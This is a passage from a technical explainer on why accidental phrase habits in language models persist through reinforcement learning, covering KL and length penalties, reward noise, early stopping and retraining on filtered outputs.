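A neutral habit returns to its original frequency. Without the penalty, training would eventually remove both harmful habits, but with it they settle at the frequencies shown. The penalty therefore helps remove habits that reinforcement learning added, but it also preserves those the reference model already had. For a model that is right half the time, GRPO's rescaling of rewards would roughly double the shifts in the logit, which would weaken this protection but not remove it.

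The penalty also limits neutral drift. With single-response updates, α = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the pull towards the reference balances the random changes, keeping the logit typically about √(αs²/2β) = 0.56 from its reference value. A phrase that starts at 50% would stay mostly between 36% and 64%, whereas without the penalty it could drift to either extreme.

Rad and colleagues find the same pattern for wrong answers. With a KL penalty and an uninformative grader, the share of wrong answers returns to its level in the reference model. With a misleading grader, the penalty stops the model from always being wrong, but the model still ends up worse than the reference. With an informative grader, the penalty stops wrong answers from disappearing completely.

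### Length penalties

A length penalty lowers the reward for useless text, but this steady push against the text has to overcome the noise in the rewards. In the earlier example, the penalty reduced the reward by 0.05 for a 500-token digression and by 0.001 for a ten-token opening. If the model includes each in half its responses, the penalty's cumulative effect matches that of the noise after about 400 responses for the digression and about a million for the opening. The penalty treats phrases of the same length alike, and it also lowers the reward for useful reasoning.

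### When habits last

An accidental habit can last because it doesn't lower the reward, because the model rarely tries an alternative, because training ends too soon, or because developers reuse the model's outputs.

Habits that don't affect performance are the hardest to remove. More data, better graders and finer credit assignment make it easier to detect when a habit harms performance, so they don't help against a neutral one. Removing a neutral habit reliably requires something that acts against it directly, such as a penalty or a reference model that seldom shows the habit. A habit can also be neutral only within the training tasks. A phrase that makes no difference in mathematics might annoy users in conversation, but training on mathematics would never penalize it for that.

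The second condition protects harmful habits that appear in nearly every response. A habit with d = 0.01 that appears in 99% of responses needs about 250,000 responses before its harmful effect on reward is as large as the noise. At 99.9%, it needs about 2.5 million. Rad and colleagues point out that in their equations, a response whose probability has reached zero can never return. For a softmax policy, the bandit proofs guarantee eventual recovery but don't limit how long it takes, and a sampler that drops unlikely tokens can prevent it.

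How much early stopping matters depends on how much a habit lowers the reward. Suppose a run makes 300 updates with 1,024 responses each, or about 307,000 responses in total. If the model uses a habit half the time and each use lowers the expected reward by less than about 0.002, noise has more influence than the lost reward on whether the habit grew or shrank by the end of the run. For a habit the model uses 1% or 99% of the time, that threshold is about 0.009.

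The change can also be very small even when it is in the right direction. With α = 0.1, a habit with d = 0.01 that starts at 50% would fall only to about 48% after 300 updates. A large network can learn faster, because each update adjusts many weights that affect the same phrase. Problems the model has mastered contribute little to this change.

Training a new model on an older model's outputs lets a habit outlast the model that acquired it. Keeping only the correct responses does not remove a neutral habit, and it removes a slightly harmful one slowly. If responses with a phrase are right 49% of the time and those without it 50%, each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the odds of the phrase by 0.98. A phrase that began in 50% of responses would still appear in about 45% after ten rounds.

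Filtering works faster, but developers must first notice the habit, as OpenAI did with goblins. Otherwise, the next model learns the habit by imitation before its own reinforcement learning begins. This imitation-trained model then usually serves as the reference for the KL penalty, which pushes the habit's frequency back up whenever reinforcement learning lowers it.
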